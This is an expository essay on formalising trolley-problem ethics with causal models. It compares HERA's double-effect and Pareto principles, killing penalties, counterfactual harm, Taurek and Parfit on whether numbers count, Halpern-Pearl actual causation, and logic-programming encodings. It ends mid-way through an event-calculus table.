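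The boat case has different equations. The crew can throw the heaviest person out (*a*₁) or refrain (*a*₂). The boat sinks if *c*₁ is true, the heaviest person dies if *c*₂ is true, and the three other passengers die if *c*₃ is true:

*c*₁ := ¬*a*₁

*c*₂ := *a*₁ ∨ *c*₁

*c*₃ := *c*₁

The sign ∨ means "or", so the heaviest person dies if the crew throws him out or the boat sinks. His death has a utility of −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the others have a utility of −3 and their survival +3.

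| | Boat sinks | Heaviest person dies | Other three die | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw him out | no | yes | no | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Refrain | yes | yes | yes | −1 − 3 = −4 |

Refraining has no good consequences, so throwing meets the first condition automatically. It meets the second by saving the three. Its only bad consequence is the man's death, which also happens if the crew refrains, so it meets the third. Throwing therefore dominates refraining, and the Pareto principle forbids refraining, as the utilitarian principle does. Double effect also permits the throw in Lindner and colleagues' model, but only because their test for causation does not count the throw as a cause of the man's death.

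That verdict depends on the second equation, which is a claim about what would happen to the man if the crew did nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn against writing the case like the switch, with one death if the crew acts and three if it does not. But if the man were a strong swimmer close to the shore, those equations would be right, neither option would dominate, and the crew could no longer argue that he loses nothing.

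The list of options also matters. Suppose that throwing out any one of the four would keep the boat afloat. Each option dominates doing nothing, but none dominates another, because each kills someone the others would spare. The Pareto principle then requires the crew to throw somebody out but doesn't determine whom. In the usual story, the author settles this by making only one passenger heavy enough that throwing them out would keep the boat afloat.

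Dominance depends on whether utilities are positive or negative, not on their size. Kuhnert and colleagues describe a hijacked airliner that terrorists threaten to crash into a populated area. If the military shoots it down, the passengers die but the people on the ground do not. The equations are the same as in the boat case. Kuhnert and colleagues stipulate that the passengers' deaths are less bad than the deaths on the ground, but neither verdict depends on this. With 200 people aboard and 100 on the ground, shooting would still dominate, because the 200 die either way.

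Because only the signs of the utilities matter, the treatment of 0 can change the result. Kuhnert and colleagues' printed definition counts a consequence as bad if its utility is 0 or less. If survival is worth 0, the survival of the three passengers is then a "bad" consequence of throwing the heaviest person out, and throwing no longer dominates. They say that the survival value does not affect their findings, which is true if only utilities below 0 count as bad, as in the HERA paper, but false under their own wording. The wording is probably a slip, because their worked example lists the heaviest person's death as the only bad consequence of throwing him out.

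Kuhnert and colleagues expected people to find a dilemma harder when the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagree about it. The principles disagree about the trolley problem's switch case and the pregnancy dilemma but agree about the boat case, so the researchers predicted that people would find the first two harder.

The 44–16 split between the trolley and the boat is strong evidence of a difference. If the participants had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 10,000. The 38–22 split between the pregnancy dilemma and the boat is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Kuhnert and colleagues report *p* ≤ .05, but an exact two-sided test on 38 out of 60 gives about .052. The participants also used a slider to rate how much harder their chosen dilemma was, and those ratings did not differ significantly.

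The difference could also have other explanations. Kuhnert and colleagues did not test the airliner, so the boat was the only dilemma of its kind in the experiment, and it may have seemed easier for reasons unrelated to dominance. The instructions also told people to aim at saving lives, which favours the utilitarian answer. The experiment supports the idea that people notice when the victim would have died anyway, but it does not show that they compare options by anything like the Pareto definition.

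### A penalty for killing

Neither the utilitarian total nor the Pareto comparison depends on who caused a death. A modeller who thinks this matters can subtract a penalty *k* for each person the agent kills, in addition to the 1 subtracted for each death. If survival is set at 0, throwing the switch has a utility of −1 − *k* and refraining has −5, so throwing it has the higher utility only if *k* is below 4.

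With HERA's survival values, the comparison is between 4 − *k* and −4, so the limit on *k* rises to 8. A penalty of 6 would therefore require throwing the switch in HERA's model but forbid it in the other. The choice of survival value does not affect a plain utilitarian's decision, but it matters to anyone who adds a penalty, because the penalty has to be on the same scale as the difference in value between living and dying.

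*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposes a general version of such a penalty. Its opening example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80%, yet doctors prefer the first. The paper explains this preference by comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened without treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, but Treatment 2 harms 10% of all patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

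They define harm, *h*, as the amount by which a person is worse off than he would have been under some default action, and replace the utility *U* with

*V* = *U* − *λh*

The number *λ* is the agent's harm aversion. At *λ* = 0, the agent treats a harm and an equal benefit as cancelling out. At *λ* = 1, it will cause one unit of harm only for more than two units of benefit.

In the switch case, with refraining as the default, the result depends on whether the modeller calculates *h* for the group or for each person. If *U* is minus the number of deaths, throwing the switch improves it from −5 to −1, so the group suffers no harm and *λ* has no effect. If the modeller calculates *h* for each person, the workman is worse off by 1 and nobody else is worse off. The total harm is then 1, throwing the switch has a value of −1 − *λ*, and *λ* has the same effect as *k*.

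Beckers and colleagues agree that Treatment 1 is less harmful but dispute the figures. One of their objections is that Richens and colleagues compare each treatment only with no treatment, although the patient could also have had the other one. They calculate that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%. Any positive penalty still favours Treatment 1, but the difference in harm falls from 10 percentage points to 4.

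A penalty *k* above 4 reproduces Foot's verdicts on the judge and the driver. The judge would kill one innocent man to prevent a mob from killing five people. Framing the man has a utility of −1 − *k* and refusing has a utility of −5, so the judge should refuse. The driver kills someone whichever way he steers. Killing five has a utility of −5(1 + *k*) and killing one has a utility of −(1 + *k*), so he should steer towards the one however large the penalty is. With the same penalty, the bystander should not throw the switch, which also follows from Foot's explanation.

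The harm-averse formula gives a different answer for the driver if the modeller takes carrying straight on as the default. Steering then harms the one man, carrying on harms nobody by definition, and carrying on into the five scores higher whenever *λ* is above 4. Richens and colleagues allow the default to vary with the question. For a drug it might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it would be standard clinical practice, but a runaway tram has no equally obvious default.

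No single penalty *k* can match the common verdicts on both the switch and footbridge cases. The agent should throw the switch and push the man if *k* is below 4, and do neither if *k* is above 4. To match both verdicts, the modeller needs one penalty for deaths that are side effects and a larger one for deaths that are means, perhaps 2 and 10.

She then has to sort the deaths into means and side effects before she can assign any utilities, and that sorting is the task of the fourth clause of double effect. The penalties also set how many lives must be saved to justify killing someone as a means. At a penalty of 10, pushing one man has a utility of −11, so it becomes the better option when it saves 12 people. A prohibition that stops applying at some number is a form of what philosophers call threshold deontology. HERA's fourth clause would forbid the push even if a million people were on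 the track.

### Prohibitions written as utilities

A modeller can always write a prohibition as a utility for one agent with a fixed list of options. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assign utilities to whole worlds, which include the agent's action, so the modeller can give a low enough utility to any world in which the agent does something prohibited. Philosophers call this consequentialising. The resulting number may no longer measure how good or bad an outcome is.

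In Foot's example, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. The hostages' deaths would be killings too. If *k* applies to every killing, the disutility of refusing is 5(1 + *k*) and that of framing the man is 1 + *k*, so the judge should frame him however large *k* is. To get Foot's verdict that he should refuse, the modeller has to apply *k* only to killings by the judge. A member of the mob would need a different utility function, one that applies *k* to his own killings and not to the judge's. The two men would then assign different values to the same set of deaths, so neither function would be a neutral measure of the outcome.

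Permissions are also hard to represent in this translation. Thomson held in 1985 that the bystander may throw the switch, not that he must. An agent who maximises utility is required to throw it if *k* is below 4 and forbidden to if *k* is above 4. Both options are permissible only when *k* is exactly 4, and adding a sixth person to the main track would then make throwing the switch a duty. Adjusting the penalty therefore cannot represent the view that the choice is up to the bystander. A modeller who holds that view needs a different rule for deriving permissions from utilities.

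The penalty does not correspond to a loss for anyone on the tracks, either. If the trolley hits the workman, he loses the same thing, his life, whether or not a bystander sent it his way. One philosopher denied that even the −5 for the other track measures a loss to anyone, though that figure seems easier to defend because it only counts people who die.

### Whether the numbers count

Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that the number of people an agent could save is not in itself a reason for choosing whom to help. He used a case of Foot's in which six people will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. If he had no special concern for any of the six, Taurek would flip a coin to give each of them an equal chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.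 Most people think the drug's owner should give it to the five.

Taurek's main argument begins with a case in which David owns a drug that can save either him or the five. Taurek thought that David may save himself, and that the five could not expect him to give up the drug because their deaths would be worse than his. David could reply that their deaths would be worse for them, but his own would be worse for him. Taurek argued that if David does nothing wrong by saving himself, someone else who owned the drug would do nothing wrong by saving David.

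Taurek's second argument starts from the common belief that people may save a friend instead of five strangers. He thought that if the five deaths created a duty to save the larger number, a mere preference for one person could not cancel it. An army doctor with a duty to treat five soldiers could not escape that duty by saying he liked someone else better.

Both arguments rest on the view that if five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek gave the example of minor headaches, which do not add up to a migraine for anyone, however many people have headaches. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because their value to him adds up. But he cares about a person's death because of what it means to that person, and it means the same to each of the six.

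In a causal model, this view rules out a utility of −5 for the group. Each person on the main track would have a separate −1, and nobody would be entitled to add them up. But Taurek was writing about whom to help, not whom to kill, and he says that the five would be murderers if they attacked David to get his drug. His argument therefore removes the utilitarian reason for throwing the switch without showing that the bystander may throw it.

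Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David's permission to favor himself doesn't give anyone else permission to favor him. Most of us believe that we may save our own arm instead of a stranger's life, because we need not give up so much for a stranger. It doesn't follow that a third party, who would lose nothing either way, may save one stranger's arm instead of another's life. Taurek had accepted that a third party may do this. Parfit thought that few others would accept it, and that the argument from David's drug fails without it.

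He answered the argument from friendship similarly. If we only slightly prefer David, we should save the five. If we love him, his death would be a terrible loss to us, and a duty to help strangers may give way to such a loss even if a contractual or military duty would not.

Parfit also found nothing mysterious in a sum of suffering. One person who has fifty headaches suffers more than if she had one, although she never feels all fifty at once. Fifty people with one headache each also suffer more in total than one person with one headache, although no single person feels it all. On this view, the −5 does not have to be any single person's loss. Parfit ended by arguing that Taurek's own concern for equality supports counting the numbers: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

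Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that equality does not settle the dispute. He compares the people in danger to voters who each prefer their own rescue. Parfit's view resembles majority rule, while Taurek's resembles a unanimity rule, since the five cannot outvote David. Both rules treat voters equally, because swapping two voters' names never changes the result. But one extra vote always breaks a tie under majority rule, whereas the tie may remain under the unanimity rule. Muñoz finds Taurek's conclusion close to incredible, but he doubts anyone can refute it from premises both sides accept.

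The comparison also explains why the Pareto principle favors throwing the heaviest man out of the boat but doesn't settle the switch case. The people on the two tracks want different outcomes, so neither choice has unanimous support. In the boat, the heaviest man dies whatever the crew does, and three passengers gain if he is thrown out, so nobody is worse off.

Taurek's view cannot be expressed by giving each outcome a single number. Suppose an agent can save only Al, only Bob, or both Bob and Cait. On Muñoz's reading, Taurek would not let her save only Bob when she could also save Cait without making anyone worse off, so saving both must have a higher utility than saving only Bob. She may choose freely between Al and Bob, so those two outcomes must have equal utilities. Saving Bob and Cait then has a higher utility than saving Al, so she must save Bob and Cait, which Taurek denies.

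Muñoz concludes in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* (2022) that Taurek has to give up the transitivity of "better than", the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. He thinks Taurek's view can survive this if value has several dimensions. The Pareto principle works this way when each person has a separate variable.

In *Save the Five*, Barnett (2024) tries to persuade Taurek's followers by starting from a premise they should accept, that we ought to make a person more likely to survive whenever this changes nothing for the others. In the example, six people are about to be stranded on two islands. A die has already decided which of them will be alone on the smaller island, but nobody has seen the result. A rescuer must choose now where to send the only ship.

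Barnett splits the decision into six. For each person, the rescuer can arrange a rescue that works only if that person's number came up, with a probability of 1/6, or one that works only if it did not, with a probability of 5/6. Choosing between these for six people gives 64 plans. If a plan gives someone the 1/6 chance, the rescuer can improve that person's chance without affecting the others. The only plan the rescuer cannot improve in this way gives everyone a 5/6 chance, and it amounts to sending the ship to the five.

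A follower of Taurek could reply that the numbers stop mattering once the rescuer knows who is on which island. Barnett asks what she would have to learn about them. It seems odd that learning the lone person's place in an alphabetical list, or even his name, could release her from a duty to save the five. Barnett thinks the most promising answer is detailed knowledge of the people's lives. On that answer, she would still have to save the larger group when everyone involved is a stranger.

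Whoever sets a program's utilities usually does so before anyone knows who will be on which track, much as Barnett's rescuer decides before seeing the die. Taurek himself did not object to a policy of saving the larger number if the people who share a rescue ship agree to it in advance and none of them knows where he will be when he needs it. But he thought the agreement would be unfair to a minority who live permanently at the thinly populated end of an island, since they would help pay for a ship that always goes to the other end first. A railway worker who always works alone could object to the −5 for the same reason.

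## Letting die and the test for causation

A utility of −5 measures how bad the deaths on the main track are, but not whether a bystander who leaves the switch alone caused them. This causal question matters for double effect and the do-no-harm principle, which both depend on what an act causes. In a causal model, whether the bystander caused the deaths depends first on how the modeller represents "doing nothing".

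### Two ways to write doing nothing

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model of the switch case, *O*₁ = 1 − *A*. The five would have lived if the bystander had pulled the lever, so his doing nothing is a but-for cause of their deaths.

In HERA's model, refraining has its own variable, *a*₂, which does not appear in the equation for the five deaths, *c*₂ := ¬*a*₁. If the program sets *a*₂ to false, the five still die, so refraining did not cause their deaths. Lindner and colleagues chose this deliberately because, in their view, refraining never directly causes harm, although it might let harm happen.

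The five deaths still have a cause in their model. Making *a*₁ true would save the five, so ¬*a*₁, the fact that the bystander does not throw the switch, is a but-for cause of their deaths. This never counts against him under HERA's principles, because they apply only to what the chosen action variable causes. Refraining and not throwing the switch are the same behaviour in this case, but in the model only not throwing it causes the five deaths.

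Applying HERA's principles and utilities to both codings gives different results for a bystander who does nothing:

| | One action variable | Separate variable for refraining |
|---|---|---|
| What doing nothing causes | five deaths (−5) and the workman's survival (+1) | nothing |
| Total for the fifth clause of double effect | −4 | 0 |
| Do-no-harm principle | forbidden | permitted |

With one variable, the do-no-harm principle forbids both throwing the switch and leaving it alone, so the bystander has no permissible option. This coding also gives refraining consequences worth −4, so the principle of double effect applies to refraining, and the fifth clause forbids it.

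Using a separate variable for refraining is open to a technical objection. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that different variables should not represent logically related events, and that the values of a single variable should be mutually exclusive. If one variable represented whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly, an intervention could make her say it loudly without saying it. HERA's test for refraining has a similar fault because it involves a case in which the bystander neither throws the switch nor refrains from throwing it.

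Lindner and colleagues wanted the extra variable for cases with three or more options, but a single variable with more values can also represent those cases. If the bystander could also brake, *A* could be "throw", "brake" or "refrain". Refraining would again be a but-for cause of the five deaths, because another value of *A* would have prevented them. A modeller who wants refraining to cause nothing therefore needs a philosophical reason for that choice.

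### Whether omissions are causes

People who think killing is worse than letting die can explain the difference by causation or by something else. Foot explained it by the strictness of our duties, and her view could still be right if the bystander's inaction causes five deaths. HERA's separate variable makes the difference causal, because a bystander who lets people die causes nothing. The one-variable model does not distinguish killing from letting die. A strict consequentialist does not need this distinction, but anyone who agrees with Foot has to add it to the principle or the utilities.

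Philosophers also disagree about whether omissions cause anything at all. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, set out the dispute with a story about a neighbour who fails to water some flowers in hot weather. The flowers die if it is hot and nobody waters them. The trolley has the same structure. If *T* = 1 means that the trolley runs away, then

*O*₁ = *T* × (1 − *A*)

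The five would have lived if the trolley had not run away, or if the bystander had thrown the switch. The runaway trolley and the bystander's failure to throw the switch are therefore both but-for causes of the deaths. The parties to the dispute accept the equation that describes this dependence, but they disagree about which but-for causes should count as causes.

Halpern and Hitchcock represent the disagreement by ranking possible situations according to how normal they are, where "normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. To show that something is a cause, one describes an alternative in which it is absent and the effect does not occur. Halpern and Hitchcock accept the alternative only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. Applied to the trolley, their four rankings come out as follows:

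| Philosophers | View of omissions | Ranking | The bystander's inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Beebee, Michael Moore | never causes | not acting is always more normal than acting | not a cause |
| David Lewis, Jonathan Schaffer | genuine causes | throwing the switch is about as normal as the trolley's never running away | a cause like the runaway trolley |
| Phil Dowe, Ned Hall | causes of a secondary kind | throwing it is at least as normal as not throwing it, but less normal than the trolley's never running away | a lesser cause |
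| Sarah McGrath | causes if the agent was supposed to act | depends on the agent's duties | a cause for a signalman on duty, not for a passer-by |

HERA's coding gives the same answer as Beebee and Moore, and the plain one-variable model gives the same answer as Lewis and Schaffer.

Each answer has drawbacks. If omissions are never causes, the modeller must be able to tell omissions from actions. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is doing something or merely not breathing. It would be just as unclear whether a bystander acts when he lets go of a lever that springs back unless held.

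If omissions are ordinary causes, an outcome can have a great many causes. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) discusses a patient, Billy, whose doctor forgets to treat him. The hospital has 99 other doctors who could have treated him, and if the model has a variable for each of them, each one's failure to do so is a cause of Billy's illness the next day. Likewise, if ten people stand beside the switch and nobody throws it, each person's failure to throw it is a cause of all five deaths. Halpern and Pearl would leave out the variables for people nobody expects to act, or disallow the settings in which those people act. They think a modeller can defend this choice, but before the program calculates anything, she must decide who was expected to act.

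McGrath's view rules out the other doctors as causes more directly. In their 2011 paper, Halpern and Hitchcock rank situations, with higher numbers for less normal ones. A situation has rank 1 if the assigned doctor treats Billy, rank 2 if nobody treats him, and rank 3 if an unassigned doctor treats him. Nobody treated Billy, so the actual situation has rank 2. Only the alternative with rank 1 is normal enough to count, so only the assigned doctor is a cause.

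This makes causation depend partly on duty, which is awkward for a principle that derives duties from causation. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that their method needs norms that someone can identify before deciding what caused what. If the norm is "don't cause problems", nobody can tell whether an agent broke it without first deciding what the agent caused. HERA's do-no-harm principle is a norm of this kind, so a modeller who follows McGrath has to supply a separate list of duties.

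Asking people what they regard as causes will not avoid the difficulty. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she needs one. Only assistants are allowed to take the pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem at 2.2 on average and the same statement about the assistant at −1.2, although the problem depended equally on both. A replication on a scale from 1 to 7 found a smaller difference, with averages of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The professor's 4.05 is close to the midpoint, so the evidence that norms affect people's answers is stronger than the evidence that people firmly blame him.

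Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separate causation from blame. In their model, inaction can cause an outcome just as action can, but the agent's degree of blame is lower if acting would have been burdensome.

### But-for causes and actual causes

A program could do without a test for causation and attribute to the agent every difference between the world before his choice and the world after it. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object that if a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the trolley changed course, the program would attribute that death to the agent. Some programmers instead make the workman's death part of the definition of pulling the lever, which Sarmiento and colleagues say in some way equates pulling it with shooting someone. They recommend modelling the lever's effect on the trolley and working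 out from that what caused the death.

The but-for test works in the switch case, but it fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have shattered it with his own rock if she had not. Most people would say Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, even though the bottle would have shattered without it.

Halpern and Pearl's wider notion, actual cause, has three conditions. The version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*:

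- **AC1.** The cause and the effect both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of other variables, *W*, such that the effect does not happen if we change the cause and hold the variables in *W* at the values they actually had.
- **AC3.** The cause is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. AC2 is the main condition. The set *W* may be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

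For Suzy and Billy, let *ST* and *BT* be 1 if each of them throws and *BS* be 1 if the bottle shatters:

*BT* = 1 − *ST*

*BS* = *ST* ∨ *BT*

| | *ST* | *BT* | *BS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and we hold *BT* at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. In the third row, we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, and the bottle survives. Her throw therefore satisfies AC2 and is an actual cause.

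Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, sometimes allowed *W* to take values it did not actually have. The difference matters when either of two events would be enough to produce the outcome. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine two factories that discharge waste into a lake at the same moment, each releasing enough to leave a village without drinking water. On the 2005 definition, each discharge is a cause, because we may suppose that the other factory released nothing. On the 2015 definition, only the two discharges together are a cause, and each is part of it. A programmer who uses the 2015 definition in a do-no-harm principle has to make the principle cover parts of causes too. Otherwise, two robots, each running one factory, could ruin the water supply without either violating the principle.

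There is no agreed definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes Halpern and Pearl's definitions as by far the most influential, but it mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them and compares twelve definitions. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

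### The boat case under both tests

The boat case has the same equations as the Suzy and Billy case, with the variables renamed. Throwing the heaviest man out corresponds to Suzy's throw, the sinking to Billy's throw, and the man's death to the bottle breaking.

The crew does not cause the man's death under the but-for test, because if we make *a*₁ false, the boat sinks and he drowns anyway. The crew does cause his death under the actual-cause test, because he lives if we make *a*₁ false while holding fixed that the boat does not sink.

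Lindner and colleagues mention that Halpern has definitions that go beyond but-for causes, but consider these irrelevant to their purposes. Leaving them out doesn't change the result in their own example. With three other passengers, the good effects of the throw are worth 3. Subtracting 1 for the man's death leaves 2, so the fifth clause holds whether or not the death is counted.

The choice of test does matter if there is only one other passenger. Lindner and colleagues do not discuss this variant, but their clauses are easy to apply to it. The deaths of the heaviest man and the other passenger each have a utility of −1, and the survival of each has a utility of +1.

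| Throwing the heaviest man out | But-for test | Actual-cause test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the throw cause his death? | no | yes |
| Total with three other passengers | 3, permitted | −1 + 3 = 2, permitted |
| Total with one other passenger | 1, permitted | −1 + 1 = 0, forbidden |

The fifth clause requires a total above 0, so it fails in the bottom right cell. The other four clauses hold under both tests. The throw has a utility of 0 in itself, the crew intends only to save the other passenger, and the man's death is not a means of doing so, because removing his weight keeps the boat afloat.

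With *n* other passengers and a survival value of *s*, the total is *sn* under the but-for test and *sn* − 1 under the actual-cause test. At *s* = 1, the verdicts differ only when *n* is 1. At *s* = 0.25, they also differ in the original case, because saving three people is worth only 0.75. The do-no-harm principle does not use totals, so however many people are aboard, it permits the throw under the but-for test and forbids it under the actual-cause test.

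The two tests give the same result for a crew that does nothing. Even if we count inaction as a possible cause, the crew's inaction does not cause the heaviest man's death, because he would also have died if they had thrown him out, whichever facts we hold fixed. Their inaction does cause the sinking, and the sinking causes his death, but in Halpern and Pearl's theory a cause of a cause need not be a cause of the final effect. Under the actual-cause test, then, throwing the man out causes his death but leaving him aboard does not. This matches the ordinary distinction between killing him and letting him die, without requiring a separate variable for refraining.

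### Which test suits a moral principle

The actual-cause test gives an unattractive verdict on the boat with one other passenger. If the crew obeys it, two people die instead of one, and the man the principle protects is one of them. Double effect gives the same total of 0 for a bystander who diverts a trolley from one person onto another. That bystander kills somebody who would otherwise have lived, whereas the heaviest man was going to die anyway. Only the but-for test captures this difference. A programmer could change the fifth clause to accept a total of 0, but the principle would then permit both acts.

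Courts use the but-for test to decide whether an act caused an injury. The test also suits an agent deciding what to do, because it shows what difference each option would make. But it is too lenient for cases where someone does harm that somebody else was about to do. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a story of Hitchcock's in which an assassin poisons a drink that a backup assassin would have poisoned if the first had not. The victim would have died anyway, so the first assassin's act is not a but-for cause of the death, and the do-no-harm principle permits it.

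Double effect can fail here too. Suppose somebody pays the assassin for pouring the poison, whether or not the victim drinks it, and the fee is all he intends. The death has a utility of −100, the fee +1 and the pouring 0. By the but-for test, he causes the fee but not the death, so the total is 1 and all five clauses hold. By the actual-cause test, he also causes the death, so the total is −99 and the principle forbids the poisoning.

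The assassin's equations for the death are the same as the crew's, so a test that uses only the equations must count both as causes of a death or neither. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. Another of their examples makes it harder to trust a comparison with Suzy. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives as it would have done anyway. If the model has a variable for each track, we can hold fixed that the train is not on the left-hand track. Without the flip, the train would then not have arrived, so the flip counts as an actual cause of the arrival, though few people would call it one.

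Normality can separate these cases. Halpern points out that a train failing to take the left-hand track when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened, so that alternative does not count. The same reasoning applies to an overloaded boat staying afloat with everyone aboard, so the crew would not have caused the man's death. In the assassin's case, the alternative is that nobody poisons the drink. That is more normal than what happened, so the assassin did cause the victim's death. Most people would probably want these verdicts.

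The modeller has to supply the ranking, however, and Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a suitable choice could make any causal claim false. They usually assume that variables normally follow their equations, but they note that the assassin example is an exception. The assassin's backup would have used the poison, yet they treat the backup's not using it as normal because poisoning people is wrong. One could defend this by saying that an agent may take the laws of physics as given but may not excuse himself by pointing to somebody else's planned crime. That is a moral view about excuses, and it has to be in the model before the program can determine who caused the death.

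A modeller who prefers the but-for test could instead describe the effect more precisely. Halpern and Pearl discuss a forest that escapes a fire in May because of heavy rain in April, then burns in June. The rain caused the fire to occur in June rather than May, but it did not cause there to be a fire. Similarly, if the boat would have sunk at one o'clock and the crew throws the man out at noon, they cause him to die at noon rather than at one. The model then needs a utility for the lost hour. If a life is worth 100 and the hour 1, throwing him out to save the other passenger has a total utility of 99, so it is permissible. But by the same reasoning, an assassin whose backup would have struck a minute later takes only a minute of life, which a modest fee would outweigh.

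The test needs some such time limit in any case. Everybody dies eventually, so if "he dies" has no date attached, no killing is a but-for cause of a death. So even in the switch case, *c*₁ has to mean that the workman dies that day, or in that accident.

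## Harm as a means: the footbridge case

In both the switch case and the footbridge case, one man dies if and only if the agent acts, so the agent causes his death under both the but-for test and the actual-cause test. Thomson's test for using a person distinguishes the cases by whether the five could be saved without him.

### The push in two equations

Let *a*₁ stand for the push, *a*₂ for refraining, *c*₁ for the man's death and *c*₂ for the deaths of the five. The simplest model of the footbridge case is:

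*c*₁ := *a*₁

*c*₂ := ¬*c*₁

The first equation also appears in HERA's model of the switch case. The second has ¬*c*₁ where the switch model has ¬*a*₁, because the push can help the five only through its effect on the man.

As long as nobody intervenes, *c*₁ has the same value as *a*₁, so the two models give the same deaths and the same sums. Pushing totals −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining totals 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian principle therefore requires the push, and the Pareto principle permits both options, exactly as in the switch case. The models come apart only when the program makes *c*₁ false and leaves *a*₁ true:

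| | The one dies | The five die | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts, in either case | yes | no | 4 |
| The agent refrains, in either case | no | yes | −4 |
| The agent acts and we set *c*₁ to false, switch case | no | no | 6 |
| The agent acts and we set *c*₁ to false, footbridge case | no | yes | −4 |

In the last row the rescue fails, so the man's death is a but-for cause of the five people's survival. His death, worth −1, is therefore a means to their survival, worth +5, and the fourth clause of double effect forbids the push. The other four clauses hold if the modeller gives pushing a utility of 0 and writes {*a*₁, ¬*c*₂} as the agent's intentions. Changing one term in one equation has reversed the verdict, even though the utilities are the same.

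Foot counts means among the things people intend. A modeller who agrees with her would add *c*₁ to the list of intentions, and the second clause would then fail as well. *c*₁ also covers both the trolley hitting the man and his death, so the model cannot describe a case where he stops the trolley and survives. Giving the collision its own variable can change the verdict.

If the agent refrains, the same equations make the man's survival a but-for cause of five deaths, which sounds as if he is to blame. The fourth clause does not apply here, because it covers only bad events that lead to good ones.

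The but-for test is less reliable when more than one death would do the job. Suppose the agent pushes two men at once, either of whom is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If *c*₃ is the second man's death, then

*c*₃ := *a*₁

*c*₂ := ¬*c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₃

If the program makes *c*₁ false, the second man still stops the trolley, and if it makes *c*₃ false, the first man does. Neither death on its own is a but-for cause of the rescue, so the fourth clause holds. The total is −2 + 5 = 3, so the fifth clause holds too. A program that checks each death separately would therefore forbid the agent to push one man but permit it to push two. On Halpern's 2015 definition, the two deaths together are an actual cause of the rescue. A programmer could use that definition to repair the fourth clause, provided the clause covers every part of a cause.

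### Labels written in by hand

The equation *c*₂ := ¬*c*₁ is a claim about trolleys and bodies that an engineer could in principle test. In an earlier program, from 2007, Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya supplied the moral conclusion directly. They wrote both trolley cases as logic programs, which are lists of if-then rules.

In the rules for the switch case, the trolley turns onto the side track if the agent considers throwing the switch, and it then kills one person if a human is on that track. If the trolley turns and *N* people die, the agent has saved the men by "niKill(*N*)", a non-intentional killing.

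In the footbridge case, shoving something puts it on the track, and anything heavy on the track stops the train. A human on the track counts as one death and an inanimate object as none. If a human stops the train and *N* people die, the agent has saved the men by "iKill(*N*)", an intentional killing. The program rejects every option that includes an intentional killing, then ranks the rest by their consequences.

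Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, reprint these rules and object that the rules build the verdict into the description of the case. The programmer specifies that the killing on the footbridge is intentional, so the program never infers it. The conditions for "iKill" are a human, a stopped train and a death, which would fit an unintended killing just as well. Anyone who wants to add another trolley case has to write another program and decide on its label.

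The objection is good. If somebody swapped the two labels, the program would permit the push and forbid the switch, even though every physical fact in it was unchanged. The objection applies to HERA's second clause, which depends on a list of intentions that the modeller writes by hand, but it does not apply to the fourth clause, which the program computes from the equations.

### Moving the train one section at a time

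Berreby and her co-authors wanted a description of the world that contained no ethics, to which a programmer could then add moral rules. They used the event calculus, a logic from the 1980s for tracking what is true at each moment. Properties of the world, called fluents, start and stop being true as events occur. They distinguish actions, which need an agent, from automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold.

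They divide the track into numbered sections. The train begins on section 0 of the main track, with five people on main section 4 and one person on side section 3. Another person stands on a bridge. The switch and the push are both available in this one situation, and the agent must choose one of them at time 0. Four kinds of event can occur:

| Event | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
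| Switch | the train is on main section 0 | the train leaves main section 0 and is on side section 0 |
| Push | the man is on the bridge | the man is on main section 2 |
| Run | the train is on some section | the train is on the next section |
| Crash | the train and a group of people are on the same section | the people are dead and the train is no longer on that section |

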